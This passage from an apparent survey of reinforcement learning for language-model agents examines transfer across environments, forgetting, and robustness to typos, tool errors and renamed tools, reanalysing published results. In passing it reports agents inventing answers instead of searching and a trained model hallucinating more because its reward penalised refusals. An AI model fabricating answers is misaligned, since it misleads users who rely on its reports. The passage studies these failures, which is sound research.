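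A longer run of 500 billion tokens, on a longer-context version of the base model, raised the score on SWE-bench Multilingual from 55.8% to 62.8%. Pass@3 also rose, which Singhal and colleagues take as a sign that the model can solve problems it couldn't before. Three attempts are too few to support this, because pass@3 also rises when a model becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve.

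They did not compare mid-training with an equal amount of extra fine-tuning, but their results for a 120-billion-parameter model allow a rough comparison. The table shows first-attempt success rates as percentages.

| Mid-training tokens | Fine-tuning tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE | BrowseComp subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 billion | 71.3 | 65.9 | 52.1 | 6.4 | 64.2 |
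| None | 100 billion | 72.9 | 69.0 | 53.9 | 11.7 | 61.8 |
| 65 billion | 33 billion | 71.9 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 10.4 | 65.0 |
| 280 billion | 100 billion | 74.3 | 67.9 | 51.8 | 15.7 | 64.8 |

Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens uses about as many tokens as mid-training on 65 billion and fine-tuning on 33 billion. At that budget, fine-tuning alone scored higher on all four coding tests and lower only on BrowseComp. Several of the differences are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign in the table that mid-training uses the tokens more efficiently. It may have an advantage only once further fine-tuning has stopped helping. Singhal and colleagues report that their models were close to that point at 100 billion tokens, and the much larger mid-training run did raise the score on DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks.

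Another of their reasons for keeping fine-tuning short is that a long stage can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. Their own evidence on reinforcement learning is limited to one short run, because clear gains were hard to obtain with the smaller model and the larger one was too expensive to train. These results show that mid-training can produce a better agent after fine-tuning, but whether it also raises the reward that reinforcement learning can reach remains untested at this scale.

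### Agents without general pretraining

General pretraining may not be necessary for an agent that works in a single environment. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 5 million to 50 million parameters (less than a hundredth the size of a typical 7-billion-parameter model) from random weights. They first trained each agent to imitate a larger language model's successful trajectories in one environment, then trained it further there with PPO.

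In a version of ALFWorld where the agent must ask about missing details, the small agent solved 74.4% of unseen tasks after reinforcement learning, compared with 67.9% for the model that supplied its demonstrations. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, it averaged 14.3 achievements during the last stage of training, compared with 12 for its demonstrator. In a version of WebShop with 1,000 products, however, it fell short of its demonstrator's 70% success rate. It reached 50.0% with PPO alone and 67.2% when the researchers kept adding lessons from a larger model during reinforcement learning.

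A separate agent that played Crafter from images improved greatly with reward after a narrow start. The 12.6-million-parameter agent averaged 9.0 achievements after imitation, then 18.5 after 50 million decisions of reinforcement learning with the same kind of additional lessons. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra, which had not trained specifically on the game, averaged 16.9 in a text version.

These agents still benefited indirectly from pretraining, because the models that produced their demonstrations had learned from general text. The small agents themselves needed only enough examples to succeed occasionally, rather than that general knowledge, and a little over 1,000 recorded decisions was enough for a first few successes. An agent that succeeds in 3% of attempts would win at least once in about a fifth of groups of eight attempts, which is plenty for GRPO to learn from. The drawback is that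 each agent can do only one job, and reward training preserved only the part of its output that affected the score. After PPO, 72% of the text-based Crafter agent's responses repeated the marker that introduces an action, which had never happened before reward training.

### Gentler fine-tuning

Preparatory training that disturbs too much of what a model already knows can leave reinforcement learning with less to build on, especially in domains that the demonstrations don't cover. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) covers research that links overtrained starting models, whose outputs have become too uniform, to poor results under GRPO. One proposed precaution is to measure the model's entropy before reinforcement learning begins.

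The damage may come mainly from low-probability tokens. Supervised fine-tuning raises the score of each demonstrated token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so the increase is about ten times as large for a token at 0.1% as for one at 90%. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* limits the updates from low-probability tokens. Compared with standard fine-tuning, this improved performance after reinforcement learning by 7.09% across benchmarks for agents and reduced forgetting on unfamiliar tasks by 11.54%.

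*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies PPO's clipping to fine-tuning, which limits how far a token's probability can grow relative to a recent copy of the model. In one experiment, the limit most often affected words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are part of a long reasoning style the model was still learning. *PG-SFT* (2026) points out that this rule doesn't tie the model to its original probabilities, so many small changes can still add up to a large one. Other methods mix the base model's probabilities into the training target.

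The form of the demonstrations also matters. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to name the best chess move directly gave the strongest results after reinforcement learning, but the model's written reasoning often did not match its moves. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves gave comparable results, and the reasoning matched the moves.

Clipping is least suitable for teaching an agent behaviour that its prior makes very unlikely, because demonstrations of that behaviour contain many of the tokens whose updates clipping limits. If each round of training could multiply a token's probability by at most 1.28, a token that starts at 0.1% would need about 25 rounds to reach 50%.

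## Do the learned changes carry over to other environments?

An agent trained by reward in a web shop may later have to work in a household simulator or a code terminal. It could bring useful habits with it, such as rewriting a query after a poor search, or habits that only work in the shop. Two studies trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in held-out environments, meaning ones not used for the reinforcement learning. Their results seem to conflict. Xi and colleagues found that agents usually improved slightly, while Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that they usually got worse.

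### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they used three environments:

- SearchQA, in which the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine
- TextCraft, in which it makes Minecraft items from recipes
- BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the yellow ball"

They first tested transfer within each environment by splitting its tasks into easy and hard ones, based on how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached when trained on hard tasks. The effect was smaller in SearchQA, where training on easy questions raised the hard-question score from 10.4 to 21.1. Agents also needed fewer turns. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model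 averaged 4.2 turns per task, down from 10.8.

Xi and colleagues report that training on easy tasks and then on hard ones usually works best, but this order produced the highest overall score in only five of their ten combinations of model and environment.

Easy and hard tasks share the same pages, commands and rules, so the gains could come from general skills or from learning how one shop works. Only a test in a different environment can distinguish the two.

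### Small average gains in unfamiliar environments

The table shows the 7B model's average score after training in each environment. Only WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
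| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

In the environment used for training, scores rose by an average of 50.7 points for the 3B model and 41.5 for the 7B model. In held-out environments, the average gains were 3.3 and 3.4 points. Scores rose in 28 of the 40 held-out tests, but some of the changes could be noise, because many were only a few points and the test sets had 90 to 400 tasks.

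Much of the 7B model's average held-out gain comes from BabyAI, where training in any of the other environments raised its score by 6 to 13 points. Without BabyAI, the average gain is about 1.7 points. On ALFWorld and SearchQA, the average change was zero or slightly negative. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict rules about valid actions and a lack of useful feedback in those two environments.

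Training the 7B model in SearchQA produced the largest held-out gain, raising its WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In an example from the paper, the agent pasted the whole instruction into the search bar before this training, but afterwards it searched for the key details and found a suitable product. The two environments have different pages and commands, but both reward a well-chosen query, so this looks like a shared behaviour pattern. Training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only two points, partly because SearchQA scores are hard to improve even by training in SearchQA itself, which added only 15 points.

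The largest loss was also in WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every turn, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent came to depend on the list. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all their results. After the same training, the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. The 7B model improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which don't list valid actions either. Training an agent in BabyAI without the list would test the explanation directly.

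### How trained agents fail

Xi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini sort the trained agents' failed attempts into eight types. In one type, confirmation bias, the agent becomes confident that it has found the answer or finished the task and stops checking. This type accounted for more than 10% of failures in every environment.

In SearchQA, agents often guessed or invented an answer instead of searching for it. This accounted for 23.8% of failures by agents trained in SearchQA and 21.2% of failures by agents trained elsewhere. The agents trained in SearchQA failed less often overall, but many of their failures were still of the kind that the third view attributes to general-purpose models.

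The difference between familiar and unfamiliar environments was clearer in WebShop. Among agents trained elsewhere, 21.9% of failures came from losing track of what they had already done or found, compared with 4.3% among agents trained in WebShop. The analysis doesn't compare the same agents before and after training, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning caused any of these errors or just failed to remove them.

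### Training in one environment after another

An agent could also learn several environments in sequence, as long as each new one doesn't erase what it learned before. Xi and colleagues tested all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments with the 7B model. The score in the first environment fell by an average of only two points during training in the second. The WebShop score stayed at 85 or higher whichever environment came next. But the TextCraft score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after SearchQA training, and the ALFWorld score fell from 92.0 to 85.6 after BabyAI training.

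After training in an earlier environment, agents scored higher in the later one than with training there alone in only five of the 20 pairs, and on average they scored about two points lower. The paper describes their performance as equal or better. Earlier training did little to prevent agents from learning a new environment, but it rarely raised their final score. Training in all five environments in sequence gave results similar to training on a mixture of them, although the agents forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA along the way.

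Earlier research on single-turn tasks also found that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that some of those studies used old datasets that the models had probably seen in pretraining. When they trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation and financial charts, standard reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting. Xi and colleagues used only environments older than Qwen2.5, so their results may also understate the forgetting that would occur on unfamiliar tasks.

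GRPO's KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent forgetting, because it measures how far the model has moved only on the current task. Luo and colleagues prove that what matters is movement on the earlier one:

$$|\eta(\tilde\pi)-\eta(\pi)| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi,\pi)}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the expected reward on the earlier task, $\tilde\pi$ is the model before the new training and $\pi$ is the model after it. $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token on text that the old model writes for the earlier task. If this divergence is zero, the model forgets nothing. But the bound is very loose for long responses. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and responses can be 1,000 tokens long, an average divergence of 0.002 is enough for the bound to allow the reward to fall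 from 1 to 0. The bound is therefore a reason to measure the change on the old model's text for the earlier task, but it can't be used to predict how much a model will forget.

### Mostly losses with a Llama model

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and ScienceWorld. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, which would have made any loss there impossible to see. They therefore prepared two starting models:

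- The *shop-started* model had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%. It still almost never succeeded in ScienceWorld.
- The *warmed-up* model had supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld, mixed with a smaller number of model-written attempts from ALFWorld and WebShop.

Each agent then trained with reinforcement learning for 150 steps in one environment. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, across the held-out environments. The last column is for agents that trained with irrelevant text added to their observations.

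| Starting model | Trained in | Gain in that environment | Held-out average before | After training | After training with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop-started | ALFWorld | 47.2 | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Shop-started | WebShop | 23.6 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| Shop-started | Sokoban | 36.0 | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| Warmed-up | ALFWorld | 60.6 | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Warmed-up | WebShop | 28.7 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
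| Warmed-up | Sokoban | 35.7 | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| Warmed-up | ScienceWorld | 20.2 | 24.8 | 22.5 | not tested |

Standard training lowered the held-out average in every row. Of the 18 results behind these averages, 16 fell and two rose, each by less than two points. The researchers trained with three random seeds and averaged the last four checkpoints of each run, which makes the results more reliable than those from a single run.

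### Which environments do less harm

For the warmed-up model, ScienceWorld training caused the smallest held-out loss, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues suggest that two properties of the environment explain this order. *State information richness* is the amount of text the agent must process, measured as the average number of characters in a state. *Planning complexity* is the average number of steps the warmed-up model takes, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps. Realism doesn't explain the order, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and caused a smaller loss than ALFWorld, which simulates household chores.

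| Environment | State richness (characters) | Planning complexity (steps) | Average held-out change, warmed-up model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

The two environments with the smallest losses scored fairly high on both measures. WebShop required less planning, and ALFWorld had shorter states. But four environments are too few to show that these two properties explain the losses, and ALFWorld's planning score is only slightly below ScienceWorld's. The planning measure also depends heavily on how often the model fails. If four attempts in five fail, the score is at least 40, even if the solutions are short.

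Harder environments might cause smaller losses only because the agent learns less in them. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained the warmed-up model in Sokoban for 300 steps instead of 150. Its gain in Sokoban rose to 68.4 points, more than the 60.6-point gain in ALFWorld. Its average held-out loss rose to 4.7 points, still less than the 6.7 points after ALFWorld training. The amount learned therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, though longer training reduced Sokoban's advantage.

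### Adding irrelevant text

State richness is easier to change than planning complexity, so Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the observations during training. In ALFWorld, the agent might read about a cracked bowl unrelated to its task. WebShop pages gained advertisements and unsuitable products, and Sokoban boards gained unreachable objects outside the room. The goals, rules and rewards stayed the same. Adding too little text had no visible effect, and adding too much made the training task hard to learn.

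The added text raised the held-out average in all six comparisons and had little effect on performance in the training environment. The shop-started model improved less than the paper reports. Calculated from its success rates, the relative gains are about 20% after ALFWorld training (the paper's table gives 33%), 22% after WebShop (36%) and 30% after Sokoban (43%).

The method reduced the damage more often than it produced new ability. In five of the six comparisons, it recovered between about a sixth and two-fifths of the average drop in held-out performance. In the sixth, the warmed-up model trained in WebShop, it recovered nearly all of the drop. Agents trained with added text finished above their starting level in only one of 15 individual tests, in which WebShop training raised ALFWorld success from 21.9% to 25.8%.

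Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence that richer states cause better transfer. The added text helped in their experiment, but it also varied from one attempt to the next. That variety might have stopped the agent from relying on exact wording, even if the length of the text didn't matter. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph to every observation would help separate the effects of length and variety.

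### What supervised warm-up protects

Comparing the two starting models also shows how earlier fine-tuning affects what an agent later forgets. The warm-up data covered ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld but not Sokoban. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

| Trained in | Tested in | In the warm-up data? | Shop-started model | Warmed-up model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
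| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |

The warmed-up model lost much less in the environments that its fine-tuning had covered. The ALFWorld and WebShop data included both failed and successful attempts, so even imperfect examples may help a model keep what it knows about an environment. In Sokoban, which was not in the fine-tuning data, the warmed-up model lost four to five points while the shop-started model lost nothing.

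The loss in Sokoban appeared only after reinforcement learning. Before that, the warmed-up model was slightly better than the other model, so a developer who tested it only after fine-tuning would have missed the problem. This evidence comes from just two comparisons in one environment, and the models' earlier training differed in more than the warm-up. Still, it suggests that a warm-up can improve an agent in the environments it covers while making other abilities easier to lose.

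### Written reasoning and transfer

In the main experiments, the agents wrote out their reasoning before each action. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments with agents that wrote only the action in both training and testing. The held-out success rate was lower without reasoning in 13 of the 17 comparisons. The difference was largest when the warmed-up model was trained in ALFWorld and tested in WebShop, where it succeeded 30.5% of the time with reasoning and 1.0% without it.

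The paper reports some of these losses as more than 200%, but a success rate cannot fall by more than 100%. Based on the rates themselves, removing reasoning cut the warmed-up model's held-out success by about 81% after ALFWorld training, 36% after Sokoban, 30% after WebShop and 22% after ScienceWorld. It cut the shop-started model's success by 72% after ALFWorld training and 6% after Sokoban, but raised it by 10% after WebShop.

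Reasoning mattered less in the training environment. The warmed-up model's success rate in Sokoban rose by 60.7 points without reasoning and 35.7 points with it, while in WebShop reasoning roughly doubled the gain. An agent can apparently learn to go straight from a familiar observation to a good action, but in a new environment it may need written reasoning to work out what the commands do and how they relate to the goal.

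The researchers removed reasoning from both training and testing, so we can't tell at which stage it mattered. The untrained model might also have done worse without it. But ALFWorld training must have caused most of the drop in WebShop success, because the warmed-up model without reasoning still succeeded there 25.8% of the time after Sokoban training and 32.5% after ScienceWorld training.

### What could reconcile the studies

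The studies disagree partly because only Xi and colleagues tested in BabyAI, where transfer was easiest. But their results also differ in the environments they share. After training in ALFWorld, both Qwen models' WebShop scores rose by about six points, while the Llama model's success rate fell by 19 points from the shop-started version and eight from the warmed-up one.

The studies also scored WebShop differently. Xi and colleagues gave partial credit, whereas Liu and colleagues counted only successful purchases. An agent that more often bought the right type of product in the wrong colour would improve only on the partial-credit measure. This difference can't explain the ALFWorld results, because both studies counted only complete successes there. After WebShop training, the 7B Qwen model lost two points on ALFWorld and the 3B model gained ten, while the Llama model lost 15 or five, depending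 on its starting version.

Starting ability is probably more important. The Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop before those 20 steps of reinforcement learning, so when later training halved the shop-started model's success rate there, it mostly removed a skill that the model had learned recently and incompletely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already had some ability in WebShop before any reinforcement learning, and after training fully there, it kept nearly all of that skill through training in other environments. Starting ability doesn't explain why the shop-started model got worse in ALFWorld, where the original Llama model already had some ability.

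Qwen and Llama models may also differ in how easily they forget. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and trained the starting models to imitate those answers in their original order. They measured how far each model's final success rate fell below the best rate it had reached on each problem. On programming, the average gap was 12.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 4.7 for Qwen2.5-3B. On mathematics, however, the gaps were 7.3 and 7.9, so the Llama model did not forget more in general. Both tasks were single-turn.

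The two studies used different interfaces even where the environments had the same name. Liu and colleagues listed the valid actions or command templates in every environment and showed the agent only its most recent observations. Xi and colleagues listed valid actions only in BabyAI and kept the full history. The Llama model had a list in every test, so dependence on a list can't explain its losses. Training both models in the same version of each environment, with the same scoring, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

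### Shared skills and interface habits

An agent that has learned a general skill should still be able to use it when the commands and layout change. Writing better search queries is one such skill, since it carried over from SearchQA to WebShop. Ignoring irrelevant text may be another, because practising it in one environment usually helped in others. High scores in the training environment are weaker evidence of a general skill. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) renamed WebShop's actions, and the score of an agent trained on demonstrations fell from 61.2 to below 5.

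The sequential experiments suggest that an agent can keep separate habits for different interfaces. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent in WebShop and then in BabyAI, its WebShop score stayed at 86.4. When they trained another in TextCraft and then in BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0. BabyAI training therefore reduced WebShop performance mainly in agents that had never trained there and had no established habits to follow.

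If training in one environment ties behaviour to one interface, more varied training should help it carry over to others. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied only the harness around the model. On a set of office tasks in an unfamiliar harness, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct through a single harness lowered its score from 6.8 to 5.8, while training through 18 harnesses raised it to 14.8.

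*Agent World Model* (2026) varied the number of training environments. It used a language model to generate small software applications, each with its own database and tools, and trained Qwen3 models in them with GRPO. Training a 4B model in 10 of these environments severely lowered its scores on unfamiliar tool-use tests. Training in 100 raised them substantially, and training in 526 raised them further. Even with the same model and algorithm, then, whether training improves or worsens performance on unfamiliar tests can depend on how varied the training environments are.

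The gains were largest on simple tasks. On the tool-use test BFCL, training in 526 environments raised an 8B model's score from 53.6 to 80.3 on tasks that needed few tool calls, but only from 43.9 to 45.0 on those that needed the most. An unhelpful habit also carried over. The 8B model's score on BFCL's hallucination tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8, probably because the training reward encouraged tool calls and penalised refusals. The researchers connected the agents to every test through a standard tool interface like the one used in training, which removed one common obstacle to transfer.

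## Do the learned changes withstand noise, tool failures and renamed tools?

Even when an agent's environment and task stay the same, users may misspell their requests, servers may time out and software companies may rename their tools. Robustness is how well performance holds up under such disturbances. Reinforcement learning might improve robustness by letting an agent practise recovering from mistakes, but it might also make the agent depend on details that never varied during training.

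### How much common disturbances cost

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) took 199 tool-use tasks from existing tests and disturbed them in 22 ways, based on bug reports and earlier studies of agent software. In a typical task, the agent reads a request and a list of tools and has to make the right call. The study tested 21 models, nearly all with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives typical losses in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model on undisturbed tasks.

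| What changes | Example | Number of types | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The request contains typos | 4 | under 5 |
| Choice of tools | A second tool has the right tool's name but the wrong parameters | 6 | 10 to 20 |
| Tool details | A tool with "Budget" in its name has a higher listed cost than the right one | 6 | about 40 |
| Runtime errors | The first call returns a timeout message | 6 | about 30 |

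Although the average loss from changes in wording was low, typos alone lowered the models' scores by 3 to 13 points. Rephrased text usually did little harm. Larger models were not reliably more robust. For example, Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points to runtime errors, while Qwen3-8B lost 29.3.

Some measured losses depend on debatable scoring. Models did worst, with about 10% correct, when the right tool had an abbreviated name. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the benchmark accepts a call to "cou_info.cap" but not to the original "country_info.capital". The user states no preference about cost or speed, so calling the original tool seems reasonable, and the 40-point loss probably overstates the practical problem. For runtime errors, the test replaces the result of the agent's first call with an error message and scores the agent's next response. Repeating the correct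 call earns full credit even if the message says the credentials are invalid, although a real service would probably reject the call again.

### Reinforcement learning without disturbances

The drop in accuracy caused by disturbances is a poor way to compare a model before and after training, because it grows when the model improves on undisturbed tasks and stays the same on disturbed ones. The next table therefore gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as percentages, rather than the drop. ToolRL is a published recipe that trains models to call tools with GRPO, using about 4,000 undisturbed examples. Zhou and colleagues developed ToolRL-DR, which uses disturbed examples instead.

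| Training | Undisturbed | Wording | Choice of tools | Tool details | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| ToolRL | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| ToolRL-DR | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

Ordinary ToolRL training improved accuracy in every condition except runtime errors. Two other models show the same pattern. ToolRL raised the undisturbed accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by 13 points, but its accuracy after runtime errors fell from 36.8% to 32.5%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 11 points in undisturbed accuracy and fell from 34.3% to 33.2% after runtime errors, a drop too small to mean much by itself. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, most of the decline came from two kinds of error. Its success rate fell from 19.1% to 7.0% after a "too many requests" message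 and from 19.6% to 10.6% after a message about invalid credentials.

A likely reason is that ToolRL's training examples contained no such errors, so training didn't reward the model for keeping its ability to recover from them. Multi-turn training gives an agent more chances to practise recovery, and Zhu and colleagues found that it improved recovery in longer tasks. Results on AgentRobustBench are mixed. Qwen3 models trained with MUA-RL, which uses conversations with simulated users, scored higher after runtime errors than ordinary Qwen3 models at 8 billion parameters (44.9% against 38.0%) and at 32 billion (46.6% against 37.7%), but lower at 14 billion (42.6% against 49.8%).

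Training by imitation did far more damage than training by reward. The model fine-tuned by imitation almost never recovered from an error, although its accuracy on undisturbed tasks was close to what it had been before fine-tuning.

### Training on disturbed examples

ToolRL-DR uses domain randomisation, a method from robotics. Robot developers vary the friction, lighting and other properties of a simulator so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range the robot trained on. Zhou and colleagues likewise replaced ToolRL's training examples with versions that contained 16 of the 22 disturbances. They left out all six runtime errors, because these can only occur while a tool is running and the examples were fixed text.

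After training with disturbances, accuracy on undisturbed tasks was 64.3%, against 63.8% for ordinary ToolRL. With only 199 such tasks, each figure has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the test could miss a moderate drop in accuracy. Accuracy when tool details were misleading rose from 18.8% to 31.2%. The training did not improve the choice of tools, even though six of its 16 disturbances affected that choice.

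The most surprising result is that ToolRL-DR reduced the accuracy lost to runtime errors from 31.5 points to 23.1, or by about 27%, without any practice on such errors. The improvement over the untrained model is smaller. Accuracy after runtime errors was 37.1% before training, 32.3% after ToolRL and 41.2% after ToolRL-DR, so more than half of ToolRL-DR's advantage over ToolRL comes from avoiding the drop in accuracy that ToolRL caused.

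Training on one kind of disturbance also helped a little with another. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model only on disturbed wording and choices of tools, its accuracy with misleading tool details rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When they included misleading details in a training set of the same size, accuracy reached 30.3%, so most of the improvement required training on those details directly.

### Did the model learn to retry?

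Zhou and colleagues suggest that ToolRL-DR taught the model to retry more persistently. Their failure counts partly support this. In 1,194 cases with runtime errors, the ToolRL model made no second call 380 times, typically telling the user that something had gone wrong. The ToolRL-DR model made no second call about 240 times. It made 140 more second calls than the ToolRL model and got 106 more cases right.

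About 47% of the ToolRL model's second calls were correct. At that rate, the 140 additional calls would account for about 66 of the 106 additional successes. The other 40 would have to come from better calls, so more frequent retrying probably explains most of the improvement, but not all.

The counts don't include the untrained model, so they can't establish whether ToolRL-DR created a habit of retrying or preserved one that ToolRL had weakened. Responses to a single error are also weak evidence of persistence. In a harder test, the ToolRL model got the same timeout up to three times in a row, and its recovery rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. Running this test on the ToolRL-DR model would show whether it keeps trying. All of this evidence comes from short tasks with one correct call, where retrying has no downside for the agent.

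### Renamed actions

A tool's name is another detail that rarely changes during training. Gu and colleagues found the collapse in WebShop as part of a larger test with 16 environments. They renamed each environment's actions once with synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and once with meaningless symbols. The tasks, the effects of the actions and the written descriptions of those effects stayed the same.

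Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned four models on demonstrations and compared them with their untrained versions. The table gives four of the results.

| Environment and model | Untrained: original names | Untrained: synonyms | Untrained: symbols | Fine-tuned: original names | Fine-tuned: synonyms | Fine-tuned: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3-14B | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
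| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-14B | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma3-4B | 48.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 82.2 | 53.0 | 51.2 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma3-12B | 22.5 | 25.0 | 27.0 | 46.0 | 31.5 | 13.0 |

Models kept widely varying shares of their fine-tuning gains when actions were renamed. A model would keep its whole gain if fine-tuning had taught it only what the actions do, and would lose the gain if it had learned only their names. Qwen3-14B kept over nine-tenths of its gain in WebShop, but in ScienceWorld it kept only about half when the new names were synonyms and a sixth when they were symbols. In ALFWorld with symbols, the Gemma model did worse than it had before fine-tuning.

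Fine-tuned agents often kept using the old action names even after the environment had rejected them. One agent in WebShop continued to write "click" when the only valid actions were "find" and "press". Models without fine-tuning almost never made this mistake, because they had not learned the old names.

Gu and colleagues also offered agents two names for each action, the original and a synonym, and counted how often they used each. In ALFWorld, the fine-tuned AgentLM-70B used the original about ten times as often as the synonym. In WebShop it used both about equally, yet removing the original names had cut its score there from 50.2 to 2.3 or lower. A preference for familiar names therefore can't explain every large drop in score.

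A model's reliance on names can also change during training. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for a database environment, its score with the original names at first rose while its scores with new names fell. The gap narrowed with further training. A developer who tracked only the original score might stop training when the model is unusually sensitive to renaming.

### Does reward encourage an agent to read descriptions?

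Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared imitation with reward by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. Both runs used about 6,000 tasks involving place searches and calculations, and similar amounts of computation. Both agents performed almost perfectly when the test conditions were unchanged.

The agent trained by reward coped better than the fine-tuned agent when the researchers replaced tool names with random identifiers, or kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to an instruction not to use it. In the second test, the untrained model lost 29.8 points of accuracy and the fine-tuned one lost 50.4. In another test, the agent's first call returned an instruction to use a different tool. The agent trained by reward usually switched, while the fine-tuned agent often carried on as though the call had worked.

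Both agents did badly when the researchers reversed the order in which two tools had to run. They often followed the order from training, even though the descriptions gave the new one. Both also became less able to adapt to empty results as training went on.

Lv and colleagues argue that reward makes an agent read tool descriptions because ignoring them loses reward. But the tool names stayed fixed in training, so an agent could earn the same reward by memorizing which name goes with which request. Another explanation is that reinforcement learning changed the model less, so it kept more of its original ability to read descriptions. Testing the untrained model and both trained agents at several points in training would help distinguish these explanations.

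### Penalising inconsistent choices

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, also start from the problem that reward can't distinguish an agent that reads descriptions from one that remembers names. Their method, CIPR, adds a signal that can:

1. Replace every tool name with a neutral identifier such as "function_01". A small program does the same when the agent is in use and translates its calls back.
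2. Make a second version of each task with new identifiers, a shuffled tool list and a worse copy of every tool, such as one marked as deprecated.
3. Train with GRPO on both versions, and penalise the agent if its probabilities for equivalent tools differ between them.

The penalty is the KL divergence of the agent's choices in the second version from its choices in the first. Suppose the agent chooses between two tools with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in the first version and 0.6 and 0.4 in the second. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It would be zero if the probabilities matched. The penalty doesn't depend on which tool is correct, so the agent still has to learn that from the reward.

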